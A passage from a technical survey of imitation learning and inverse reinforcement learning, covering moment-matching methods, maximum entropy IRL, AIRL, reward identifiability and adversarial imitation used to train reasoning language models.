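Swamy and colleagues solve these games by having one player move slowly while the other computes a best response. The slow player uses a no-regret algorithm, whose average result approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. When the policy is the slow player, the expert's own policy would have had a gap of zero against every test function used, so after enough rounds the learner's average gap is at most some small δ. At least one round's policy must therefore have a gap of at most δ. Since the test function in that round was the worst possible for that policy, no other test function can produce a larger gap.

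The reward player can also be the one that updates slowly, as in MWAL, while the policy plays a best response each round. An entropy bonus keeps those best responses from changing abruptly between rounds.

Adversarial value-moment imitation learning (AdVIL) trains a policy network and a test-function network using only recordings of the expert. At the expert's states, the test function takes gradient steps to increase the difference between its values for the expert's action and the policy's action, and the policy takes gradient steps to reduce it. The test function's learning rate is 100 times the policy's, which keeps the test function close to a best response. The policy's action goes directly into the test function rather than through an environment, so the gradient can pass through the test function into the policy, as it does in an image GAN.

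Adversarial reward-moment imitation learning (AdRIL) needs an environment but no classifier. In each round, it computes the slope of the imitation gap with respect to each state-action pair's reward (the expert's visits to the pair minus the learner's). It adds up these slopes over all rounds, and a kernel, a measure of similarity, spreads each one to nearby pairs. In the simplest version, where the kernel counts only exact matches and no state occurs twice, the reward in round k is 1 for the expert's recorded pairs, proportional to −1/k for the learner's past pairs, and 0 elsewhere. The policy player responds with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds an entropy bonus and reuses stored experience. An earlier method, SQIL, amounts to AdRIL with a fixed reward, so it lacks AdRIL's guarantee.

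DAgger-esque Qu-moment imitation learning (DAeQuIL) starts from a cloned policy and repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the expert what it would do in each of them.
3. Train a new test function to separate the expert's answers from the learner's actions as widely as possible.
4. Retrain the policy on the states from all rounds, using each round's own test function as the loss.

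DAgger follows the same procedure with one fixed loss.

Matching reward moments gives a tighter bound but requires a harder search. In a branching task where each action leads to a new state, a reward-matching learner may have to consider every complete path. With 2 actions and 20 steps, there are about a million paths, whereas a method that matches action values on given states makes 20 separate choices between 2 actions.

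### Results on simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues compared the methods on simulated robot tasks, including HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 2,083 on HalfCheetah against the expert's 2,154, and 2,526 on Ant against 2,585. These scores left little room for improvement, so the more informative comparisons used less data.

AdVIL matched cloning and ValueDice on most tasks. It converged in 50,000 training steps on HalfCheetah and 100,000 on Ant, compared with the 500,000 that ValueDice used. Training for longer could make AdVIL's performance collapse, but large fluctuations in the policy's loss were a warning sign that could be detected without access to the environment.

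The methods that practise in the environment had 500,000 steps of interaction, with 5 demonstrations on HalfCheetah or 20 on Ant. AdRIL beat GAIL on every task, and on HalfCheetah it reached a strong policy with far less data than cloning needed. Some of AdRIL's lead over GAIL may come from tuning, because Swamy and colleagues chose AdRIL's reward-update interval from six candidates and changed its sampling rule for Ant, but ran GAIL with nearly default settings.

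DAeQuIL and DAgger did equally well on a rocket-landing task, but differed on a toy task in which a drone flies through a forest and the expert swerves left around some trees and right around others. DAgger learned the average of the two, which is to fly straight ahead, and hit the first tree. DAeQuIL got much further into the forest in ten trials. Its designers had supplied two useful moments: a warning of an imminent crash, and the size of the change in heading, which ignores whether the drone turns left or right. DAeQuIL's advantage therefore depended on its designers knowing which differences from the expert mattered.

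### When learner and expert barely overlap

The largest difference in moments between two distributions P and Q, over a family F, is called an integral probability metric:

d(P, Q) = max over f in F of E_P[f] − E_Q[f]

GAIL's objective uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which has the same value for all P and Q that don't overlap. Suppose the expert always stops at position 0 on a line and the learner stops at position z. If z is not 0, the midpoint distribution puts probability ½ on each position. The relative entropy of either distribution from the midpoint is log 2, so the divergence is log 2 however far z is from 0. The best classifier gives D = 0 at every such z, so the reward stays at 0 as the learner gets closer.

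If F instead contains every function whose slope is at most 1 in absolute value, the metric is the Wasserstein distance. The best test function falls by 1 for each unit of distance from the expert, so the metric equals |z| and every move towards the expert reduces it.

The benefit comes from limiting the slope of the test functions, not from using moments. If F contains every function between −1 and 1, the metric is 2 for every z except 0, which is just as uninformative. AdVIL encourages a moderate slope by penalizing test functions when the size of their gradient departs from 0.4. AdRIL with exact matching has no slope and relies on reinforcement learning to carry credit back from the expert's states to earlier ones. GAIL's classifier is a partly trained network, which usually changes gradually between the two sets of data, so the problem is less severe in practice than the example suggests.

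Moments are also easy to estimate, because they are plain averages. ValueDice has to estimate the average of an exponential, which a few unusual samples can dominate. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this may explain why ValueDice sometimes does worse than behavioral cloning.

### What the bounds take for granted

The guarantee depends on F containing the true reward. If the closest function in F differs from r by at most η on any state-action pair, substituting it for r changes each policy's return by at most ηT, and the bound becomes (ε + 2η)T. If F leaves out something that matters to the expert, η can be so large that the bound is useless.

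The bounds also take ε as given. The convergence theorem assumes that one player can find a best response and the other can run a no-regret algorithm. Neither is guaranteed with neural networks, and a failed training run can leave ε large.

The learner estimates the expert's moments from a sample, so it may match the wrong target even if it solves the game perfectly. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman et al., 2022) gives an example in which the expert's usual action leads to one of two states with equal probability. If the second state happens to be more common in the demonstrations, a moment-matching learner may choose a wrong action to reproduce the excess, whereas cloning learns the expert's action. In another example, some states are missing from the demonstrations. Cloning has no guidance in those states, while moment matching learns to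 return to states that the demonstrations cover.

With N demonstrations, the worst-case loss is on the order of T/√N for moment matching and T²/N for cloning. Replay estimation combines the two methods. It trains a clone on half the demonstrations and runs it many times in a simulator to get a smoother estimate of the expert's visits. For runs that enter states where the clone is unreliable, it uses the other half of the demonstrations. Matching the combined estimate reduces the loss to the smaller of T^1.5/N and T/√N in problems with few states or a linear structure. For T = 100 and N = 10,000, ignoring constants and the number of states, the rates are 1 for both moment matching and cloning and 0.1 for replay estimation.

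A further assumption is that the learner could in principle copy the expert, which may not hold for a robot whose body differs from its demonstrator's. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) examines algorithms that reduce interaction by searching for improvements only around selected states, usually the expert's. Those states are poor places to search if the learner can't follow the expert through them. The paper proves that it helps to include states reached by good policies that the learner can carry out.

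### Experts who know more than the learner

The expert may also act on information that the learner lacks. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies cases where this information stays fixed during an episode and the learner can infer it from what happens. In the paper's simplest test, one of five levers is correct. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it, while the learner gets only unreliable feedback after each pull.

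A clone with access to the history can get stuck on its first guess because it treats its own past actions as the expert's. Suppose the expert picks the correct lever 95% of the time and the feedback is wrong 40% of the time. The expert pulls a given lever 95% of the time if that lever is correct, and 1.25% of the time if another one is. So when a clone pulls a wrong lever, it multiplies the odds that the lever is correct by 76. Negative feedback multiplies those odds by only 0.4/0.6, so they still rise about 50-fold after each pull that gets negative feedback. A learner that treats the pull as its own action updates only on the feedback, which lowers the odds by a third.

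In the experiments, clones that became stuck were right only one time in five, even after 2,000 pulls. The learner that discounted its own actions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Over long episodes, the theory bounds the average loss of reward-matching and DAgger-style learners by their eventual error alone, while the bound for cloning adds up the errors from the whole episode, including the unavoidable early ones. On versions of HalfCheetah and Ant with a hidden target speed, adding the last five steps of history sharply reduced cloning's performance but not DAgger's. The experiments on those two tasks did not test a reward-matching method.

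*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) addresses learning from recordings alone when some information is hidden. It distinguishes what the expert sees, such as seasonal demand for airline tickets, from noise that nobody sees in time, such as fluctuating operating costs. The method predicts the present using events from at least k steps earlier, assuming the noise has become independent by then. With 40 demonstrations of 500 steps, it beat the other imitation methods on a ticket-pricing task and three simulated robots. Its lead shrank as k grew, because older events reveal less about the present. Its worst-case loss still grows with T², and more data cannot remove one part of the bound, because the history may never fully reveal what the expert saw.

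### Experts who respond to one another

In Bergerault and colleagues' examples, learners match the experts' visits exactly and can still be exploited. These examples build on earlier work on coordinating several agents. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) consider an app that recommends routes to drivers, who may gain by ignoring the advice. They therefore compare the learner's recommendations with the expert's by regret, the most that any agent could gain by deviating. Even when the visits match exactly, the difference in regret can grow linearly with T.

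If the demonstrations cover every state, Tang and colleagues' MALICE algorithm controls regret by reweighting the data. Their BLADES algorithm queries the expert instead. Both keep the difference in regret linear in T when mistakes are recoverable. Querying is more powerful because the learner can ask about states that the experts never visit, as *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) points out. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) proves that if deviations can lead to states entirely outside the data, no algorithm can guarantee an approximate equilibrium (one in which nobody gains much by deviating) without queries.

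The number of queries needed can be large, however. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ queries to limit the gain from deviating to ε, if it can call a best-response solver. The version without the solver needs on the order of 1/ε⁸. For ε = 0.1, these rates are 10,000 and 100 million queries, ignoring constant factors.

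Cloning is enough when each expert's strategy is the best one no matter what the other players do. In that case, Bergerault and colleagues prove that no player can gain more than 2nε/(1 − γ)² by deviating, where n is the number of players and ε is the average cloning error. With two players, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.4, compared with a largest possible gain of 20.

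## Maximum entropy methods and AIRL (2008 to 2018): recovering the reward itself

A learner may match the expert's behaviour without learning anything about the expert's goals. When GAIL succeeds, its classifier outputs one half for every state-action pair that the expert and the learner visit, so it no longer ranks those pairs. If the environment changes, a new learner cannot use the classifier to decide what to do. Another line of work, which began eight years before GAIL, aims mainly to recover the reward. It assumes that the expert chooses partly at random and is more likely to choose better behaviour, so how often the expert makes each choice is evidence of that choice's reward.

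### Better paths are more likely

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to remove an ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's method, where many different mixes of policies can match the expert's feature expectations. They choose the distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's features and otherwise has the highest possible entropy, so that it expresses no preference the features don't require. If every action has a certain outcome, this distribution is

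P(τ) = e^(R(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ. The normalising constant Z is the sum of e^(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7.

At the fork with destinations B, C and D, a perfectly optimal expert always goes to B, so its choices don't show how it ranks C and D. Suppose the expert instead goes to B in 70% of runs, to C in 25% and to D in 5%. With γ = 0.5, the discounted reward of a run is the fork's reward plus the destination's. The model therefore gives b − c = log(70/25) ≈ 1.03 and c − d = log(25/5) ≈ 1.61. The expert's occasional visits to C and D show that it prefers C to D, and by how much.

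The model assigns probabilities to whole paths. Some earlier models instead assigned them to individual actions, making an action more likely if the best path following it was better. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. An action-by-action model gives each of the two roads at the first junction a probability of 50%, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The path model gives each route a probability of one third.

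### The gradient of the likelihood

Fitting the reward means making the demonstrations as probable as possible. The log-probability of one demonstration τ_E is

log P(τ_E) = R(τ_E) − log Z

Raising r(s), the reward in state s, increases the first term by the number of times τ_E visits s. It also increases Z, because other trajectories visit s too. The slope of log Z is the sum of e^(R(τ))/Z times the number of visits that τ makes to s. Since e^(R(τ))/Z is P(τ), this is the model's expected number of visits. Averaged over demonstrations, the slope in r(s) is therefore

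expert's visits to s − model's visits to s

If the reward is a neural network, the chain rule turns these differences into a gradient for its weights. As in GAIL, the environment does not need to be differentiable. When outcomes are certain and the reward is linear in its weights, the log-likelihood is concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum. At the maximum, the model's feature expectations match the expert's, so the two have the same expected return under every reward that is linear in those features.

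With discounting, the model's policy is the one that maximises J(π, r) + H(π), the return plus the causal entropy. The gradient is again the difference in visits, now discounted, and it is also the gradient of Ho and Ermon's IRL stage when the penalty on rewards is zero. In this model, the log-odds between two actions are the difference in their long-run values, including future entropy. In the two-state world, both states offer the same choice of next state, so their values differ by exactly y − x. From either state the model goes to B with probability

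q = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(y − x)))

If y − x = 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, then q = 2/3. The start contributes one visit to A. The later steps have a total weight of 1, of which one third goes to A and two thirds to B. The model's discounted visits are therefore (1.33, 0.67), the same as the hesitant learner's. The expert's are (1, 1), so the gradient is (−1/3, +1/3), and a step along it lowers x and raises y.

The gradient steps never end for this expert, because it always goes to B and q approaches 1 only as y − x grows without limit. Practical methods therefore have to penalise large rewards or stop early. If the expert instead went to B two thirds of the time, the gradient would be zero at y − x = 1.39, so the demonstrations would determine the size of the difference as well as its sign.

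Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on a map of Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments. They recorded 25 taxi drivers for 12 weeks and described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination. Their method's most likely route covered at least 90% of the driver's actual route, by distance, in 53.0% of trips, compared with 50.8% for the best action-by-action model and 43.1% for always predicting the fastest route.

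### When outcomes are random

When actions have uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply e^(R(τ)) by the transition probabilities along the path. The probability of an action is then proportional to the average of e^R over its outcomes, which makes the modelled expert reckless. Suppose one action gives a reward of 4 or −4 with equal probability and another always gives 1. The average of e^R is 27.3 for the gamble and 2.7 for the safe action, so the modelled expert chooses the gamble 91% of the time, although its average reward is 0.

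Causal entropy fixes this by averaging the reward before taking the exponential. The weights become e⁰ and e¹, and the probability of gambling falls to 27%. Most later work uses this version.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make the related criticism that the path formula tacitly assumes an expert who looks only at immediate reward. This criticism is too strong for undiscounted tasks with a fixed length and deterministic outcomes, because future values cancel along each path and the path model and the causal-entropy model give the same probabilities.

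### Estimating the normalising constant

Each gradient step requires knowing how often the model visits each state under the current reward. Ziebart and colleagues compute these visits in two passes. A backward pass sums e^R over all ways of continuing from each state, and the ratios of these sums give the action probabilities. A forward pass then follows those probabilities from the start and adds up the visits. Both passes require a list of all states and the transition probabilities, and usually neither is available for a robot arm with continuous joint angles.

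Sampling is the alternative. If trajectories come from some policy that produces τ with probability q(τ), then

Z = E[ e^(R(τ)) / q(τ) ]

Dividing by q, a technique called importance sampling, corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others. It works badly when q rarely produces the trajectories that contribute most to Z. Suppose there are 1,024 trajectories, of which one has reward 10 and the rest have reward 0. The true Z is about 23,050. If q is uniform, a batch of 100 samples misses the good trajectory about nine times out of ten, and the estimate is then 1,024. The ideal q is proportional to e^(R(τ)), because every sample then gives exactly Z, but this is the distribution the model itself defines.

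*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) approaches this ideal gradually. It alternates between improving the reward with samples from the current policy and improving the policy on the current reward plus an entropy bonus. The policy doesn't need to be optimal at any stage. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the importance weights account for the mismatch, so a few reinforcement learning steps after each reward update can be enough.

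When batches were small, Finn and colleagues had to include demonstrations among the samples used to estimate Z. Without them, the reward could rise without limit on demonstrated trajectories that the policy never produced, because the estimate of Z would not rise with it. They also penalised rewards that changed abruptly along a trajectory, and encouraged steady progress along the demonstrations.

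They tested the method on a PR2 robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. A hand-written reward for putting a plate into a dish rack had produced an aggressive motion that cracked a plate. With the learned reward, the robot succeeded at this task every time, while relative entropy IRL, an earlier method with a fixed sampling distribution, never did. When pouring almonds into a cup, the robot succeeded 84.7% of the time with the learned reward and 10% with relative entropy IRL. A reward linear in the raw inputs failed completely at pouring, so the neural network was necessary.

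The policy that the robot trained together with the reward achieved the 84.7% success rate. When Finn and colleagues trained a new policy on the finished reward, only 34% of pours succeeded. The reward explained the demonstrations locally but was unreliable elsewhere. For hard tasks, they suggested keeping the policy and discarding the reward. In the plate task, however, the learned reward worked at new positions.

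### A classifier with a reward inside

Guided cost learning alternates between a reward and a policy much as GAIL alternates between a classifier and a policy. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that the resemblance is exact if the classifier has the form

D(τ) = p̂(τ) / (p̂(τ) + q(τ)), with p̂(τ) = e^(R(τ)) / Z

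The policy's probability q(τ) is known, so training only has to find R and Z. The transition probabilities appear in both p̂ and q, so they cancel.

The log-odds of this classifier are R − log Z − log q. If a parameter of R changes, log D changes by (1 − D) times the change in R, and log(1 − D) changes by −D times it. With ∇R for the gradient of R, the gradient of the classifier's objective is

E_expert[(1 − D)∇R] − E_policy[D∇R] = E_expert[∇R] − 2 E_mix[D∇R]

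where "mix" draws half its trajectories from the expert and half from the policy. Since 2D equals p̂/(½p̂ + ½q), the last term is an importance-sampling estimate of the average of ∇R under the model. The right-hand side is therefore the likelihood gradient again, the expert's average minus the model's. Training also sets Z to its importance-sampling estimate. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals R − log Z − log q, so the policy maximises reward plus entropy.

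Here the learner's contribution enters through q, so the best R, unlike the best classifier in GAIL, does not depend on the current learner and remains useful after training ends.

### AIRL: from trajectories to single steps

The 2016 result was theoretical. When Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the trajectory classifier, it overfitted and gave the policy little to learn from. With 50 demonstrations it scored 461 on the four-legged Ant, against the expert's 1,538, and it worked only on the simplest of four tasks. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), classifies single steps instead:

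D(s, a) = e^(f(s, a)) / (e^(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

The function f is a neural network, and π(a|s) is the learner's known probability of taking the action. The policy's reward is the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s), so the policy again maximises the learned reward plus entropy. Training alternates between the two players as in GAIL. (The later method GRACE uses the classification loss only as a fitness score, so its rewards need no gradients.)

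As imitators, AIRL and GAIL are about equally good. AIRL scored 1,239 on Ant and 1,840 on HalfCheetah, and GAIL scored 1,359 and 1,643.

At the optimum D is one half everywhere, as in GAIL, but here this means that e^f equals the expert's action probability:

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s)

This f still ranks the actions. It equals the advantage, which is the long-run value of the action minus the value of the state. But Kang points out that it contains only the expert's action probabilities, which behavioural cloning could also estimate.

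In the two-state world, suppose the expert goes to B with probability 2/3 from either state. Then f is log(2/3) ≈ −0.41 for *move* in A and log(1/3) ≈ −1.10 for *stay* in A. If the two actions then swap effects, a new learner trained on f still prefers *move* in A, which now keeps it there, so using f as a reward has the same weakness as cloning the expert's policy.

To separate the goal from the way of reaching it, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

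f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state, g is the reward, and the terms in h have the form of reward shaping, which never changes how policies rank. At the optimum, g should equal the true reward and h the expert's value function, each up to a constant.

We can check the split by hand in the example. From A, going to B gives f = log(2/3) and going to A gives f = log(1/3). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the shared term g(A) − h(A) and leaves γ(h(B) − h(A)) = log 2, so h(B) − h(A) = 2 log 2. Going to B gives the same f from either state, so g(A) − h(A) = g(B) − h(B), and g(B) − g(A) = 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39. This is the difference in reward under which the model goes to B two thirds of the time. After the actions swap effects, B still has the higher g, so a learner trained on g will go there.

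### When AIRL recovers the reward

The calculation works because g depends only on the state. If g could also depend on the action, then g = log π_E with h = 0 would fit just as well, and so would infinitely many other splits between g and h. The true reward must also depend only on the state, or no state-only g can equal it up to a constant.

The states must also be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. Suppose an agent starts by day and alternates between day and night states whatever it does, so that day states are not linked to night states. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to every day reward and subtracting 2 from every night reward leaves the total discounted reward unchanged, because each night's loss, once discounted, cancels the previous day's bonus. The change therefore cannot be detected from the agent's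 behaviour, but it would matter in a new environment where the agent could remain in daylight.

Cao and colleagues found that the linking condition, as Fu and colleagues stated it, is not always sufficient. If every state offers only one action, the expert has no choices, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, even if all states are linked. They proved that linking is necessary and sufficient if outcomes are certain, or if outcomes are random and each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

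Random outcomes cause another problem for AIRL. Its f depends on which next state occurred, while log π_E does not, so it may be impossible to make them equal. Kang describes a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s′) with its predicted average. This removes the mismatch, but the actions must still be varied enough to make the split unique. All these results assume training reaches the exact optimum.

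### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state gave a reward. When the learned reward term g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. After the transition probabilities were changed, a policy trained on this reward was optimal, while one trained on a reward that could also depend on the action was only slightly better than random.

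In one AIRL experiment, the wall in a small maze was moved after the reward was learned, blocking the demonstrated route. AIRL with a state-only reward was the only method that consistently reached the goal. The GAIL policy and the rewards that depended on actions all led the agent towards the old route.

The hardest test disabled and shrank two of the Ant's front legs. With the reward learned by state-only AIRL, the robot turned round and crawled forward on its hind legs.

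| Method on the disabled Ant | Mean score over 5 runs |
|---|---|
| Policy copied from GAIL | −58.8 |
| Trajectory classifier, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

AIRL's reward was the only learned reward that transferred, although it produced less than half the score of the true reward. The state-only restriction also made imitation worse on the unchanged HalfCheetah, where state-only AIRL scored 892, about half as much as the unrestricted version. A state-only reward cannot, for example, penalise effort.

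### What a random expert can reveal

Suppose now that the reward may depend on the action, and that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is still not determined. For any list of numbers v(s), exactly one reward makes v the expert's value function while producing the same behaviour:

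r(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

A problem with n states and k actions has nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so observed behaviour gives only n(k − 1) independent constraints. This leaves n degrees of freedom, one for each state. They are the v terms, and changing them is equivalent to potential-based reward shaping.

Watching experts with the same reward but different discount factors can remove this freedom. In the two-state world, two explanations fit an expert with γ = 0.5 that goes to B two thirds of the time. In the first, B is worth 1.39 more than A. In the second, the expert doesn't care which state it is in, but gets −0.41 for taking the action that leads to B and −1.10 for taking the one that leads to A. If γ rises to 0.9, the first explanation predicts that the expert will go to B 78% of the time, because future rewards now count for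 more, while the second still predicts 67%. Watching the expert in a second environment can also remove the freedom. If the two actions swap effects, so that the one that led to B now leads to A, the first explanation predicts that the expert will go to B 67% of the time and the second predicts 33%.

In general, two discount factors or two sets of transition probabilities determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough to rule out all other value functions. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition as a system of linear equations. If the two are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

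Economists found another solution while studying dynamic discrete choice. Kang shows that their standard model makes the same predictions as maximum causal entropy IRL, although the randomness in its choices comes from private influences on each choice instead of an entropy bonus. Their solution is to assume that the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is known. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, which has a known price. Fixing these n rewards removes the n degrees of freedom, even when outcomes are random and rewards depend on actions.

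*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues what remains undetermined about the reward given unlimited data of different kinds. It allows the reward to depend on the next state as well.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions of a perfect expert | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
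| Action probabilities of a maximum causal entropy expert | Shaping, and changes that preserve each action's average reward |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Changes to impossible transitions only |

The comparisons in the last two rows come from a judge who sometimes makes mistakes, but is more likely to prefer a trajectory the more its return exceeds the other's. These mistakes are useful because we can infer from their frequency how far apart two returns are, but only if we know the exact form of the noise.

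Changes that preserve an action's average reward are harmless until the transition probabilities change. Suppose an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 either way. A learned reward of 11 for heads and −9 for tails has the same average. If heads becomes 90% likely, the true average is still 1, but the learned average is 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for actions whose transition probabilities change, the learned average can take any value. The problem disappears if rewards cannot depend on the next state, although shaping can still prevent transfer.

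### When the model of the expert is wrong

All these results assume that the expert chooses as the model describes. Skalse and colleagues concede that people are rarely optimal or random in exactly the assumed way. The model's randomness allows for mistakes, but only if mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. It does not allow for consistent bias or for wrong assumptions about what the expert values.

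Assuming the wrong discount factor can make a learner infer the reverse of an expert's preference. Suppose an expert with γ = 0.5 chooses between a reward of 3 now and a reward of 5 one step later. The later reward is worth 2.5 now, so under the model the expert chooses the immediate reward 62% of the time. A learner that knows the value of the first reward but assumes γ = 0.9 solves 3 − 0.9X = 0.5 and gets X = 2.78. It therefore concludes that the second reward is smaller than the first, and would choose the wrong one if both were available at once.

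The error may do little harm to imitation, because a policy that matches the expert's visitation frequencies still earns the same return as the expert. But it remains a problem for anyone who wants to transfer the reward or learn the expert's goals.

Another reply is that data can sometimes show that a model is wrong. A state-only reward can explain a policy only if a large set of equations has a solution, and for many policies it has none. There may also be no single reward that explains two experts observed under different conditions. But if rewards may depend on the action, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that explains any policy that assigns every action a nonzero probability, so data from a single environment can never show that the model is wrong.

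Researchers can also assume less, as Kim and colleagues do when they bound each demonstrator's shortfall instead of modelling its mistakes.

### Newer estimators

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues work on the underlying estimation problem by building on guided cost learning. It starts from the premise that earlier methods with deep networks needed several long demonstrations and many rounds of training to converge.

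Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues (2025) use the economists' anchor action in a gradient method that learns from recorded data alone. Kang explains that the estimated values must predict the expert's choices and, for the anchor action, satisfy the Bellman equation, in which an action's value is its reward plus the discounted average value of what follows. Enforcing the equation by minimising the squared error on recorded steps gives a biased answer when outcomes are random. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability and γ = 0.5. The correct discounted average is 0.5, but each recorded step gives either 0 or 1, so even the correct values have an average squared error of 0.25. More data doesn't reduce this error, and minimising it favours values that vary too little between possible next states. The method adds a correction that turns the problem into a min-max one, which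 it solves by alternating gradient steps.

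## Adversarial imitation for language models (2025 and 2026)

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks where a program can check the final answer, for example by running tests on code. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that pass more likely. Many useful tasks have no such checker. Scientists can recognise a good grant proposal, and thousands of funded ones are public, but nobody knows how to write a program that reliably scores new ones. In 2025 and 2026, several groups therefore went back to adversarial imitation, in which a classifier compares the model's answers with good examples and supplies the reward.

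Fine-tuning on the examples is simpler, but it poorly suits models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, because collections of good answers rarely include the reasoning behind them. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out that the probability of a reference answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many chains to add up. Rewarding the final answer avoids this sum, because the model generates its own reasoning and training reinforces whatever reasoning led to a well-rewarded answer.

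### Reinforced Adversarial Learning, step by step

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, call their method Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). It uses two language models, a generator (the policy) and a judge (the discriminator). The data are questions with one reference answer each. A complete answer counts as a single action, so the game has only one step. Each round of training works as follows:

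1. The generator writes reasoning and a final answer, 8 or 16 times for each question.
2. A parser extracts the answers. Malformed outputs get a reward of zero, and the judge never receives them.
3. The judge reads the question and one answer, without the reasoning, and replies with a single token, A for "reference" or B for "generated". D is the probability it gives to A.
4. Cross-entropy training adjusts the judge to raise log D on reference answers and log(1 − D) on generated ones, as in GAIL.
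5. The generator's only reward is D, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) updates the generator.

GRPO compares answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers have rewards D = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the results are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the first two answers less likely and the last two more likely, along with the reasoning that preceded each answer. A penalty keeps the generator close to its starting point.

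GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), has no upper limit, and a few very large rewards can make the policy gradient noisy. Bou and colleagues found that using D itself was more stable. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, had already analysed this choice. If π and π_E are the probabilities of an answer under the generator and the references, the best judge, as in GAIL, gives D = π_E/(π + π_E), and the generator's average reward is

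Σ π π_E / (π + π_E) = ½ − ¼ Σ (π − π_E)² / (π + π_E)

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The correspondence is not quite exact, because the best D changes as the generator changes. An exact gradient of this average would use D² as the reward instead of D. D and D² rank the answers in the same order, and both are constant once the distributions match.

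Training fails if the judge becomes too accurate, because it then scores every generated answer near zero and the remaining differences between scores mean little. Bou and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the judge's accuracy and skip its updates while that average is above a threshold, which was 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. After 20 or 50 skipped updates in a row, they update the judge anyway, so that it keeps up with changes in the generator's answers.

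For their hardest task, they also added a replay buffer and a second copy of the judge. The buffer stores answers from the last 500 rounds, and these, paired with their references, make up a third of each judge batch. Without these older answers, the judge can lose its ability to detect an earlier exploit, and the generator can start using it again. The first copy of the judge trains normally, while the second supplies the rewards and moves only 0.5% of the way towards the first at each update. The second copy takes about 138 updates to close half of any gap, so the reward changes smoothly.

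### Why the judge's gradient stops at the text

The classifier's gradient can pass through a generated image because each pixel can become slightly brighter or darker. Text can't change gradually in this way. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random. A small change in the model's weights shifts the probabilities smoothly, but the token drawn either stays the same or jumps to a different one. The slope of a sampled answer's score with respect to the weights is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

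The average score is still smooth. Suppose the generator gives a correct answer with probability p and a wrong one otherwise, and the judge scores them 0.9 and 0.2. The average is 0.2 + 0.7p, which has a slope of 0.7 in p. The policy gradient estimates such slopes from samples:

E[ D(x, y) ∇log π(z, y | x) ]

Here x is the question, z the reasoning and y the answer. As in GAIL, the only derivative is of the policy's log-probability, which here covers both the reasoning and the answer. This is how RAL trains the reasoning even though the judge's input doesn't include it. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for treating its discriminator's score as a reward.

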